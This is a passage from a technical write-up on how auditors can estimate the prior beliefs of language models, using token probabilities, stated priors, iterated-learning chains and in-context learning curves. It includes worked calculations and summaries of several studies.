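| GPT-4.1-nano | 17.7 | 29.9 | 16.5 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.5 | 18.5 | 18.8 | 22.4 |

A perfect random generator would score about 3 because of sampling noise. Stating both probabilities halved Llama's error but increased DeepSeek's, so an auditor can't choose the best wording on one model and reuse it on another. Reporting the spread across wordings along with the average is safer.

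Having the models reason in writing before answering did not reliably help either. It helped Llama slightly, but GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen showed no consistent improvement. Reasoning also changes what token probabilities mean. Once a model has written that it will choose tails, "tails" is almost certain to come next, however likely the model was to choose heads before it started reasoning.

Token splits cause a more mechanical error. Some models have a single token for "heads" but split "tails" into "t" and "ails", so the probability of "tails" is the product of two probabilities. If "t" has a probability of 0.30 and "ails" follows it 90% of the time, "tails" has a probability of 0.27. An auditor who looked only for a single "tails" token would greatly underestimate this probability, and one who read only the probability of "t" would include other words that start with that token. Repeated answers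 have a similar problem, because "AA" can be one token or two. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having the model put each answer on its own line.

The answer format also affects the forecast. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) compared the probabilities of bare labels with those of phrases that fit the context, such as a line stating the final answer. The two scores were highly correlated and usually favoured the same answer, but they were not identical. A forecast read from labels is therefore specific to those labels, and an auditor should use the same format for both prompts when comparing them.

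Finally, a model may favour a word because it is common. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models encode overall word frequencies along a single internal direction. In Pythia, this encoding appeared within the first few thousand training steps. A preference for "heads" could partly reflect how often the word occurs rather than an expectation about coins. One check is to name the sides with two invented words and then swap them. If the preference moves with the word, it is not a prior over the coin's bias.

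### Asking for a distribution

Asking a model to state its prior gives a width as well as a mean, without using token probabilities. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a language model asked for a prior on an unknown proportion gave Beta(1, 1) when it had no useful context and Beta(5, 5) when the context suggested a fair coin. Both priors are symmetric, unlike the answer probabilities that Gupta and colleagues measured, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

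Xiao and colleagues found a similar gap within a single model, Llama 3.1 70B, which could recognise coin-flip distributions that it usually failed to reproduce. They gave it sets of 100 computer-generated flips and asked whether each set came from a coin with a stated bias, and it was mostly right. When the model generated the flips itself, the same test usually rejected them, except for coins that always gave the same result.

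Statisticians have recently begun to use stated priors in practice, with increasingly elaborate prompts. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) prompts the model for at least two sets of priors, with reasons and a confidence level for each. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method, elicits the prior in a separate call that shows the model no evidence, because the later Bayesian update would otherwise count that evidence twice. An audit needs the same precaution, because any example in the prompt turns the stated prior into a posterior.

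In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such priors are by asking six models for distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They combined the conditions at random, so the answers were unlikely to appear in the training data. The priors were about as accurate as estimates from five random samples of the relevant population. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, came closer than a five-sample estimate for 74% of the health statistics but only 37% of the labour-market ones. The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and asking for percentiles instead of parameters made no material difference.

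These tests measure how accurately a stated prior describes the world. An audit has to compare the stated prior with the model's behaviour, because the stated prior could be accurate while the model's predictions follow a different one.

### Stated and implied priors

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, made that comparison for linear models, in which each patient feature has a coefficient that raises or lowers the prediction. To get the stated prior, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient. They repeated this with 100 rewordings of the task and combined the answers.

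To get the implied prior, they asked the model to act as a linear predictor without showing it any examples. They gave it 25 random inputs and found the coefficients that best fit its predictions. Repeating this with five sets of inputs for each of 100 task descriptions gave 500 sets of coefficients.

They measured the difference between the two distributions with the energy statistic,

H = 1 − (E|X − X′| + E|Y − Y′|) / (2 E|X − Y|),

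where X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, Y and Y′ are draws from the other, and E is an average. It is 0 for identical distributions and cannot exceed 1. For scale, two one-dimensional bell curves of equal width score 0.06 if their means are half a standard deviation apart, 0.19 if they are one apart and 0.46 if they are two apart.

Capstick and colleagues also tested whether the model updates its implied prior according to Bayes' rule. They used Bayes' rule to update that prior on 25 real examples, then compared the resulting posterior with the coefficients implied by the model's predictions after it had seen the same examples.

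| Prediction task | Stated prior against implied prior | Implied posterior against Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 | Not tested (private data) |
| Diabetes progression | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The stated and implied priors differed in every task. The implied coefficients often clustered around zero, while the stated priors tended to give features a clear positive or negative effect. The diabetes task is the most informative because the model's updates nearly matched Bayes' rule but started from a prior very different from the one it had stated. An auditor who relied on the stated prior would therefore have mispredicted the model.

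The small figures for breast cancer and hypothyroidism are less reliable, because the model's predictions were no longer close to linear once it had seen examples. Despite the low score for heart disease, Capstick and colleagues judged from the full distributions that the updating was inconsistent.

The width of the implied prior is also doubtful, though its centre is easier to trust. GPT-3.5-turbo ran at a temperature of 0.1, which suppresses most random variation between answers. Even if the model spread its probability over many values of a coefficient, it could still use nearly the same value each time, so the spread of the 500 estimates may mostly reflect the rewordings.

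Stated priors can also be both narrow and wrong. For an invented task with true coefficients of 2, −1 and 1, Capstick and colleagues told the model only that the relationship was linear. The model gave means of about 0.50, −0.32 and 0.56, with standard deviations of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.14. All three true values were more than three standard deviations from the means, and the model had no information to justify such small standard deviations. When the prompt gave the full equation, the stated priors were correct, but the model still struggled to apply the equation in its predictions and avoided negative answers.

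Capstick and colleagues suspect that the stated prior contains knowledge the model fails to use when it predicts. If so, the stated prior may be the better starting point for a statistical model. In their experiments, it usually improved predictions when there were few examples. But the implied prior is the relevant one for an audit, because a task prior is defined by behaviour.

A newer test can detect such gaps without assuming a linear model. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients. If the patients it chooses to treat are ill more often than the others, its decisions contain information that the stated probability leaves out. The researchers found such gaps in medical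 tasks, though the gaps were small for the strongest models. Passing the test doesn't prove that a report is faithful, since a model that chose both its reports and its decisions at random would also pass.

Stated probabilities also depend on the run and on how the event is described. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that answers sharing the same written reasoning were more alike than answers to the same question that followed different reasoning. Some of what an auditor records in a single run therefore comes from that run's reasoning. Filbry and colleagues found that models in separate chats often gave the same event different probabilities when it was described differently.

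### Generating from nothing

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) explains that each long sequence from an exchangeable model amounts to a single draw from the model's prior. The auditor therefore needs many long sequences.

Short sequences make a prior look too wide. If θ is the coin's bias and n the number of flips, the variance of the fraction of heads is

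Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/n.

A model that is certain the coin is fair has no variance in θ, but its fraction of heads over 100 flips would still have a standard deviation of 0.05.

The larger problem is exchangeability, which *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states as a condition for using de Finetti's theorem on a transformer. Without it, the forecasts can give the wrong prior. Suppose the discounted learner has a uniform prior and a γ of 0.9, and it generates its own flips. A run of heads raises its forecast of heads, which makes more heads likely, and because it keeps forgetting older flips, its forecast never settles at an intermediate value. Eventually every sequence becomes an endless run of heads or an endless run of tails. After several hundred flips, a histogram of its forecasts would have two spikes, near 0 and 1, although its prior was uniform. A test of the martingale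 property would not detect this problem.

With ordinary text, the same approach estimates a distribution over topics or kinds of document. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open-weight models 36 neutral openings, such as "Actually,", collected 256,000 continuations, and had another model label the topics. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama models wrote literature most often, at 9.1%, and Qwen models frequently wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect were common in their training data.

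These shares describe what a model tends to write, which is a prior over outputs rather than tasks. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of cases, but this did not mean it did worse on legal questions. Between 1.9% of continuations for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen collapsed into repeated phrases, so Kwon and Zou cut the text where the repetition began.

They also left out the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns. With the template, models often replied by asking what the user wanted. Those replies show how a model responds to a vague message but reveal little about its range of topics.

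### What post-training changes

Post-training can narrow the answers to a bare prompt further. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) studied prompts such as "Think of a food", where one would expect a base model to spread its probability over many foods. Post-trained models tended to commit to a topic before writing the first word. If an assistant names pizza in 45 of 50 runs, this may reflect a tendency to settle on one answer, and it is weak evidence of the probability the assistant would assign to pizza as the answer to someone else's riddle.

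Without evidence, an answer preference of this kind can look exactly like a prior. Suppose a model has a uniform prior over a coin's bias and updates correctly, but post-training has doubled the odds of its answering "heads". Its first forecast is 0.67, the same as that of an unaltered learner with a Beta(2, 1) prior. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the evidence has outweighed the unaltered learner's prior and its forecast is 0.505, but the post-trained model still forecasts 0.67 because the flips don't change its answer preference. This is another possible reason why 100 examples did not remove the error in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, though any such preference in their base models can't have come from post-training.

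Post-training can, however, weaken a model's ability to learn from examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. On ordinary benchmarks, where examples mainly remind a model of something it can already do, post-training significantly reduced accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons. But on tasks where a model had to learn something new from the examples, such as one person's opinions or an unfamiliar distribution of numbers, accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in only 7.

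Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create strong priors that examples struggle to override, but they don't establish the cause. A model that gives the examples less weight could make the same forecasts as one with a stronger prior. An auditor who has the model from before and after post-training can compare the two versions' forecasts at several context lengths. If their log odds differ by the same amount throughout, post-training has probably changed only the answers. If the gap changes as examples accumulate, post-training has affected the prior, the updating or both.

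## Recovering the prior by iterated learning

Iterated learning recovers a prior from a chain of ordinary answers, in which each answer generates the data for the next question. The auditor does not need token probabilities and never asks the model to state its prior. Under certain conditions, late answers in the chain are draws from the prior, so they show its spread as well as its mean.

### The lifespan chain

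*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) illustrates the method with men's lifespans. The first prompt asks what age a random 20-year-old man might reach, and the model answers 65. A computer then draws a whole number from 1 to 65, each equally likely, and gets 51. The second prompt asks about a 51-year-old man, and the model answers 78. The next draw, from 1 to 78, gives 32. The third prompt asks about a 32-year-old man, the model answers 89, and the process continues in the same way.

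Each answer combines the age in the prompt with the model's prior over lifespans. The starting age appears only in the first prompt, so its effect fades as the prior shapes each new answer. After enough rounds, the answers reflect only the prior.

The proof takes a few lines. Let h be the hypothesis (here the lifespan) and d the data (the current age). Suppose that at some point h is a draw from the prior p(h). The computer draws d from the likelihood p(d | h), so d has overall probability p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h). The model then draws a new hypothesis h′ from its posterior. The overall probability of h′ is

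Σ p(h′ | d) p(d) = Σ p(d | h′) p(h′) = p(h′),

where both sums run over d. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the likelihoods of all possible data sum to one. Once the answers follow the prior, they therefore continue to follow it.

This procedure is a Gibbs sampler, a standard method for drawing from a joint distribution by redrawing each quantity in turn, given the current values of the others. Here the joint distribution is p(d | h) p(h), where d is the age and h is the lifespan. The distribution of sampled lifespans approaches the prior from any starting point if the chain can get from every lifespan to every other and does not cycle with a fixed period.

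The bag with 90% fair and 10% two-headed coins illustrates the convergence. In each round, the learner sees one flip, picks a coin according to its posterior, and flips that coin once for the next round. After heads it picks the two-headed coin 18.2% of the time, and after tails it never does. If the chain starts with a two-headed coin, the probability of picking that coin is 18.2% in the first round, 10.7% in the second and 10.1% in the third, approaching the prior weight of 10%.

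### What the chain assumes

The proof requires the model to sample its answers from its posterior and the computer to generate data by the rule the model assumes. The lifespan chain may violate the second requirement.

Suppose that half of all men live to 40 and half to 80. If the age in the prompt is a random moment in a man's life, any age up to 40 favours the shorter life by 2:1, because each such age is twice as likely in a life half as long. If the model reasons this way, the chain settles at equal weights. But "a random 20-year-old man" more naturally means one of the men alive at 20, half of whom will reach 80. On this reading, the chain moves from 40 to 80 in half of the rounds and from 80 to 40 in a quarter of them. It settles at one third on 40 and two thirds on 80, although the model's beliefs about lifespans are the same in both cases.

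In general, this mismatch multiplies the weight of each lifespan by its length. If lifespans have a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 15, the chain gives a mean of 78, a small error. For a quantity whose standard deviation equals its mean, the recovered mean would be twice the true one.

The chain cannot remove a model's preference for certain answers either. If a model is twice as likely to give a round number as its posterior warrants, its answers are identical to those of a model whose prior gives round numbers twice the weight, so the chain converges to the second model's prior.

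*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) credits a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues with extending the convergence result to in-context learning, provided that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. The failed coherence tests show that an auditor can't assume that it does. Convergence also depends on the sampling settings. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly rewrites a text and always chooses the most probable token, the chain typically ends in a fixed text or a short cycle. In iterated learning, the computer's random draws can keep the chain moving. But a model with random sampling turned off gives the same answer whenever it sees the same data, so it no longer samples from its posterior, and the chain need not converge to the prior.

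### Learners who sample and learners who pick the best answer

The convergence result comes from research on how languages change. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a line of people who each learn a language from the previous speaker and produce sentences for the next. It proves that if every learner samples a language from the posterior, the distribution of languages converges to the learners' shared prior. The amount of data passed between speakers affects only how fast this happens. *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) confirms the prediction in an experiment where people learned functions from one another's answers.

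The result fails for learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages that use a word for different sets of objects, where the languages agree on half of the objects and speakers make errors 5% of the time. If learners sample, priors of 0.6 and 0.9 on the first language lead to long-run shares of 0.6 and 0.9. If they choose the most probable hypothesis, both priors lead to a share of about 0.95. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, notes that for such learners the outcome reflects the ranking of the hypotheses in the prior.

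Sometimes the chain gets even the ranking wrong. Suppose a learner picks the more probable coin from the 90:10 bag after each batch of flips. With three flips per batch, it always picks the fair coin, because even three heads raise the odds on the two-headed coin only to 8:9. With four flips, four heads raise the odds to 16:9, so the learner switches to the two-headed coin. Every later batch is then four heads, so the learner never switches back, and all chains eventually end with the two-headed coin despite its prior weight of only 10%. A learner who samples from the posterior would recover the 10% with either batch size.

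Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, analysed learners who estimate a proportion, such as how often an object goes by one of two names. With a prior of Beta(a, a) and N observations per round, learners who report their best single estimate settle at approximately Beta(c, c), where

c = 2a / (1 + 2a/N).

A uniform prior and ten observations give c = 1.67, so the chain seems to show a preference for even proportions that the learner does not have.

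Reali and Griffiths also show that a chain can reveal a bias too weak to see in a single generation's answers. In their word-learning experiments, people had a slight tendency to make inconsistent names more regular, and it became very clear after a few generations.

### Priors recovered from GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity, at a temperature of 1. The model was the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo, according to the 2025 version of their paper. They estimated when each set of chains had converged.

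| Quantity | Starting setting | Steps to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a cause that produces an effect | Combinations of 0.3 and 0.7 | 7 |
| Strength of a cause that prevents an effect | Combinations of 0.3 and 0.7 | 8 |
| Probability that a coin lands heads | 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 1 |
| Male lifespan | Maximum of 150 years | 2 |
| Film takings | Maximum of $3 billion | 11 |
| Length of a poem | Maximum of 200 lines | 10 |
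| Reign of a pharaoh | Maximum of 100 years | 8 |
| Running time of a film | Maximum of 800 minutes | 5 |
| Baking time of a cake | Maximum of 120 minutes | 3 |

For the last six quantities, GPT-4's most common answers matched those from earlier chains with people, though Zhu and Griffiths could compare the two only by eye, from published graphs. The largest difference was for the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately. GPT-4's priors were also often narrower than people's. This could be a real difference, but we would expect the same result if GPT-4 tended to give its best estimate instead of a sample. Zhu and Griffiths asked what age the model "would predict" and requested a single value, and this wording encourages a best estimate. The chain for film takings converged only at step 11 of 12, which left one step to confirm that it had settled.

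The causal chains used a story about a protein that may switch a gene on. Each prompt gave the number of active DNA fragments among 16 without the protein and among another 16 with it. GPT-4 then estimated two strengths: w₀, the probability that background causes activate the gene, and w₁, the probability that the protein activates a gene that would otherwise be off. The computer generated the next data from these estimates, using w₀ for fragments without the protein and 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁) for fragments with it. With w₀ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.7, for example, 79% of the exposed fragments should be active. In the preventive version, the protein switches the gene off, and the formula for exposed fragments is w₀(1 − w₁).

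Zhu and Griffiths then tested whether the recovered prior could predict new answers. They asked GPT-4 for causal judgements about groups of 8, 16 or 32 fragments and compared them with the posterior means of three Bayesian models. One model used the recovered prior, one used a uniform prior, and one used a "sparse and strong" prior from research on people, which favours a single strong cause. The table gives each model's correlation with GPT-4's judgements and its typical error (root-mean-square difference, on a scale from 0 to 1).

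| Type of cause | Measure | Uniform | Sparse and strong | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the effect | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Produces the effect | Error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Prevents the effect | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Prevents the effect | Error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The recovered prior beat the uniform prior in three of the four comparisons, but had a slightly larger error for preventive causes. Its clearest advantage was in the correlation for preventive causes. This is modest support for the method, because the uniform prior contains no information about GPT-4 and did almost as well. All the errors are large, at roughly a fifth to a quarter of the scale. The method assumes that GPT-4 samples its answers, which could explain part of this error, because even a perfect prior would predict only the mean of those answers.

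Finally, Zhu and Griffiths applied the chain to future events, partly because language models often avoid predicting them directly. They gave GPT-4 a completion date for a preliminary stage and asked for the date of the next stage. The preliminary stage was human-level AI for superhuman AI, and a Moon colony for a Mars colony. They drew each new preliminary date uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's last answer. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

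These dates probably do not reveal a prior, because there was no reason for GPT-4 to treat the preliminary stage as equally likely in every year of the interval. A much simpler rule can produce the same result. Suppose a model has no prior over when either stage will arrive and always adds nine and a half years to the preliminary date. Each round then halves the answer's average distance from 2024 and adds nine and a half years. Whatever the starting date, the chain settles at a median of about 2042. GPT-4 may not have followed this rule, but the median alone cannot rule it out.

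### A false prior from coin flips

In the coin chain, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The computer used this prediction as the coin's bias and generated ten new flips. Over 12 steps, the answers shifted until most were close to 0 or 100. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this as a U-shaped prior similar to people's.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found an explanation for chains getting stuck at 0 or 100 that does not involve a prior. Suppose a model reports the proportion of heads it sees as a percentage, answering 30 after three heads in ten flips. The next ten flips then contain three heads on average, but the number varies by chance. Eventually a batch is all heads or all tails. The model then answers 100 or 0, so every later batch is the same.

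The starting number of heads determines how often each outcome occurs. The expected number of heads stays the same from batch to batch, so if a fraction q of the chains ends at ten heads and the rest at none, 10q must equal the starting number. Of the chains that start from three heads, 30% therefore end at all heads and 70% at all tails. Zhu and Griffiths used starting biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.5. Across these starts, a model that reported proportions would end equally often at each extreme, just like one with a symmetric U-shaped prior.

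Their estimate of convergence in one step for the coins also looks unreliable, since they describe the distribution as shifting gradually. They judged convergence for the causal chains with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of values in two samples. If they used it for the coins too, it would probably not have detected the change, because the answers spread out symmetrically around the same centre.

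Cui and Yu proposed running the chain from different starts and comparing the results. A chain that samples from the posterior should reach the same distribution from every start, but a model that outputs proportions should not. They tried every start from zero to ten heads on six models at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Effect of the start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Strong, close to the predicted proportions |
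| GPT-4o | All heads | None |
| Gemma 2 2B | Towards all tails | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Bell curve around 50% heads | None |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low percentages of heads | None |

GPT-4o mini thus has no recoverable prior in this task. A small quirk determined GPT-4o's whole result. The model avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave all tails but not all heads, and every chain ended at all heads. Cui and Yu warn against interpreting this as a belief that coins always land heads. They did not test the GPT-4 version that Zhu and Griffiths used, so their explanation for its U-shaped result is plausible but unproven.

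In the lifespan task, all six models reached similar distributions from every start. Cui and Yu concluded that the models were sampling, but the test does not establish this. If a model answered 80 for every man under 75, its chain would also stop depending on the start within a few rounds, even though its answers never vary for those ages. If a model reports the posterior mean for a coin, its chain loses the influence of the start just as fast as it would with sampling, but converges to the wrong distribution. Cui and Yu acknowledge that a deterministic process could pass their test, and reply that this usually indicates a prior. That may be true, but the recovered distribution can still have the wrong shape.

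### When slow convergence looks like a failed test

A genuine sampler can also fail the test if the chain is too short. The following calculation, which does not come from either paper, shows how long it has to be. Suppose a learner with the prior Beta(a, b) sees N flips in each round and samples its answer from the posterior. If the last answer was θ, the next batch contains Nθ heads on average, so the average of the next answer is

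(a + Nθ)/(a + b + N).

Subtracting the prior mean, μ = a/(a + b), gives

[N/(N + a + b)] × (θ − μ).

On average, each step therefore multiplies the distance from the prior mean by N/(N + a + b). When the prior is weak, with a small a + b, the influence of the starting point takes many steps to fade. The table shows how much of this influence on the average answer remains after 12 steps, and how many steps it takes to fall below 5%.

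| Learner | 10 flips: left after 12 steps | 10 flips: steps to below 5% | 1 flip: left after 12 steps | 1 flip: steps to below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, Beta(5, 5) | 0.02% | 5 | Almost none | 2 |
| Samples, Beta(1, 1) | 11% | 17 | Almost none | 3 |
| Samples, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 32% | 32 | 0.02% | 5 |
| Samples, Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 79% | 152 | 11% | 17 |
| Reports the observed proportion | 100% | Never | 100% | Never |

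Chains converge most slowly under the U-shaped priors that are most important to distinguish from proportion reporting. Starting from three heads in ten, a sampler with a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior gives an average answer of 0.34 after 12 steps, while a model that reports proportions stays at 0.30. With 100 chains, the standard error is about 0.04, so the two are hard to tell apart.

Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2008), in *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials*, proved a stronger result for the uniform prior: the same factor, N/(N + 2), determines how fast the whole distribution converges, and the number of steps needed grows in proportion to N. They measured the distance between the current distribution and its limit as the largest difference in the probability of any event. With 100 flips per round and a start at all heads, this difference is still above 0.18 after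 50 steps but below 0.02 after 200.

Showing the model more flips per round therefore makes the chain converge more slowly. With a single flip, the Beta(0.1, 0.1) sampler converges as fast as the uniform one does with ten, while the results from a model that reports proportions still depend entirely on where the chain started. An auditor can often distinguish the Beta(0.1, 0.1) sampler from the model that reports proportions with less computation by using fewer flips than by running a longer chain.

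### Letting the model supply every step

In the chains so far, the computer generates the data, so the auditor has to guess which rule the model assumes. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) avoids this by having the model redraw every variable. In one example, the variables are a cat's breed, age, coat and hours of sleep. Each step deletes one of these values, lists the others in random order, and samples a replacement from the model's token probabilities.

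If every value always has some probability, the chain still converges to a single distribution, even when the model's answers are inconsistent with one another. Choi and colleagues describe this distribution as a compromise. For example, suppose X and Y are yes-or-no variables. When the model redraws X, the new value matches Y 90% of the time, but when it redraws Y, it ignores X and answers yes half the time. No joint distribution has both properties. If each step redraws X or Y at random, the two variables match 70% of the time in the long run, halfway between 90% and 50%. If an auditor alternates between redrawing X and redrawing Y, and always records the result after redrawing X, they match 90% of the time.

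The lifespan chain's answers may also settle from every starting point even if they do not fit the computer's rule for generating ages, so convergence alone is not evidence that the result is a prior.

Choi and colleagues tested their method on distributions with known answers, such as whole numbers from 0 to 99 with equal probability. Asking the base version of Llama-3.1-8B for one number at a time gave badly skewed results, and asking for a whole list at once made each number depend too much on the earlier ones. Redrawing the numbers in a list of 16 substantially reduced both problems. The instruction-tuned version's individual answers were biased, and the method did not remove this effect of post-training.

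The method also made related answers more accurate. With 64 true-or-false claims in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 77.6% on the TruthfulQA benchmark, compared with 70.6% when it answered each claim once in random order. This suggests that redrawing makes better use of a model's knowledge, though accuracy does not show whether the chain recovers a prior. Choi and colleagues chose the length of their chains by rule of thumb rather than with formal convergence tests.

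Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, estimate the prior without a chain. They model the log odds of each answer as the sum of a prior term shared across prompts, a known term for the evidence in the prompt, and noise, then fit the prior term to many prompts at once. In one experiment, they showed Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked how far someone had shifted the alphabet to encode them. The strings gave no evidence about the shift, yet each model had its own uneven distribution over the 26 possible shifts, with fairly narrow uncertainty intervals. The method takes much less computation than a chain, but it requires token probabilities and does not separate a prior over shifts from a general tendency to output certain numbers.

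The coin and lifespan chains above were run on models released in 2024, and newer models may answer differently. None of these 2026 papers repeats those chains on a leading current model.

### Running a chain in an audit

Before starting a chain, an auditor should repeat the same question about 100 times in separate contexts to check whether the answers vary as samples would. For example, the question could be how many heads to expect in the next 100 flips after five heads in ten. A sampler with a uniform prior outputs numbers with a standard deviation of about 15, while a model that reports the observed proportion outputs 50 nearly every time. If the answers barely vary, the chain will not recover the prior, and the auditor need not run it.

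The chains should start from both extremes and the middle, for example from zero, five and ten heads. The auditor should compare the full distributions of answers, since chains can have the same median while their spread is still changing. If chains from different starting points disagree, the auditor can use the gap between their average answers to estimate how long to run them. For a sampler with a Beta prior, this gap shrinks by the same factor at every step. A factor of 0.98 means the chain needs roughly 150 steps. If the factor is too close to 1 to measure, the auditor can show the model fewer flips.

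Once the groups agree, the auditor should repeat the chain with a different number of flips per round. Griffiths and Kalish proved that this doesn't change a sampler's long-run distribution, but it usually does change the distribution for a model that gives best estimates. For example, if a model has a uniform prior and answers with the posterior mean, the standard deviation of its answers is about 0.17 with one flip per round and 0.22 with ten, compared with 0.29 for the prior.

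The last step is to use the recovered prior to predict new judgements, as Zhu and Griffiths did for causes. The auditor should compare its predictions with those of a uniform prior and of a rule that only repeats the observed proportion. The new questions should contain little evidence, or all three will give nearly the same predictions. Zhu and Griffiths omitted this test for coins because the prior only weakly affects those estimates. After three heads in ten flips, a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior predicts 30.4% heads, a uniform prior 33.3%, and the proportion rule 30%. After one flip that lands heads, the predictions are 92%, 67% and 100%, so a few answers can show which is closest.

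## Estimating the prior from learning curves

An auditor can also vary the number of examples in the prompt and measure the probability of the correct or target response at each number, which gives a learning curve. The model needs more examples to adopt a task that is less probable under its prior, so a curve that rises later suggests a lower prior probability. The curve's steepness shows how much evidence the model takes from each example.

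The method is most useful for rare tasks. If a task's weight falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the forecast from an empty prompt hardly changes, but the learning curve can shift by more than one example.

### The two-task law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the curve that an ideal Bayesian would produce. In the simplest case there are two tasks. The target task has prior weight ρ and gives each example probability P. Its rival has weight 1 − ρ and gives each example the lower probability Q. After n examples, Bayes' rule makes the two posterior weights proportional to ρPⁿ and (1 − ρ)Qⁿ. The forecast averages P and Q by these weights, so the probability of another such example is

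p(n) = [ρPⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ)Qⁿ⁺¹] / [ρPⁿ + (1 − ρ)Qⁿ].

The log odds on the target task are simpler:

log odds after n examples = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + n × log(P/Q).

As with the fair and two-headed coins, this is a straight line that starts at the prior log odds. It crosses zero, where the two tasks have equal weight, at

n* = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) / log(P/Q).

If each example is four times more likely under the target task than under the alternative, a target task with a prior of 0.01 reaches a posterior of 0.5 after log 99/log 4, or about 3.3, examples. With a prior of 0.001, it takes about 5. The table shows both cases for P = 0.8 and Q = 0.2.

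| Examples | Weight on target, prior 0.01 | Next-example probability | Weight on target, prior 0.001 | Next-example probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The two curves have the same shape, but the second is about 1.7 examples further to the right. Each further tenfold cut in the prior shifts the curve by the same distance, so making a task a thousand times rarer shifts its curve by only about five examples.

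The crossing point alone does not determine the prior. If a task has a prior of 0.01 and each example is twice as likely under it as under the alternative, the curve crosses after about 6.6 examples. It crosses at the same point if the prior is 0.0001 and each example is four times as likely. The auditor needs the slope to distinguish these cases, so must measure the curve at several context lengths as it rises.

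### From the law to a fitted curve

Real examples contain several tokens and differ in how informative they are. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by a coefficient K, which they call the efficiency of in-context learning and estimate from the data. The slope of the log odds becomes K × log(P/Q). A model that underweights its evidence will have a low K, so the slope measures the evidence as the model weights it, not the evidence the examples contain.

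The derivation also assumes that all the examples are identical, which can distort the recovered prior. Suppose the target task outputs A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and its rival does the reverse. Each A then multiplies the odds on the target by four, and each B divides them by four. If the prior is 0.01 and the examples come from the target task, the average log odds rise linearly, by 0.83 per example.

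However, researchers usually average probabilities over many prompts before fitting a curve. In this case, the average weight on the target is 0.03 after one example, 0.47 after five and 0.83 after ten. In log odds, the first example adds 1.17, but the sixth to tenth add only 0.34 each. A straight line through the points at five and ten examples, extended back to zero examples, would give a prior of 0.14 instead of 0.01. Averaging the log odds across prompts instead of the probabilities avoids this error here.

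### A check against a known prior

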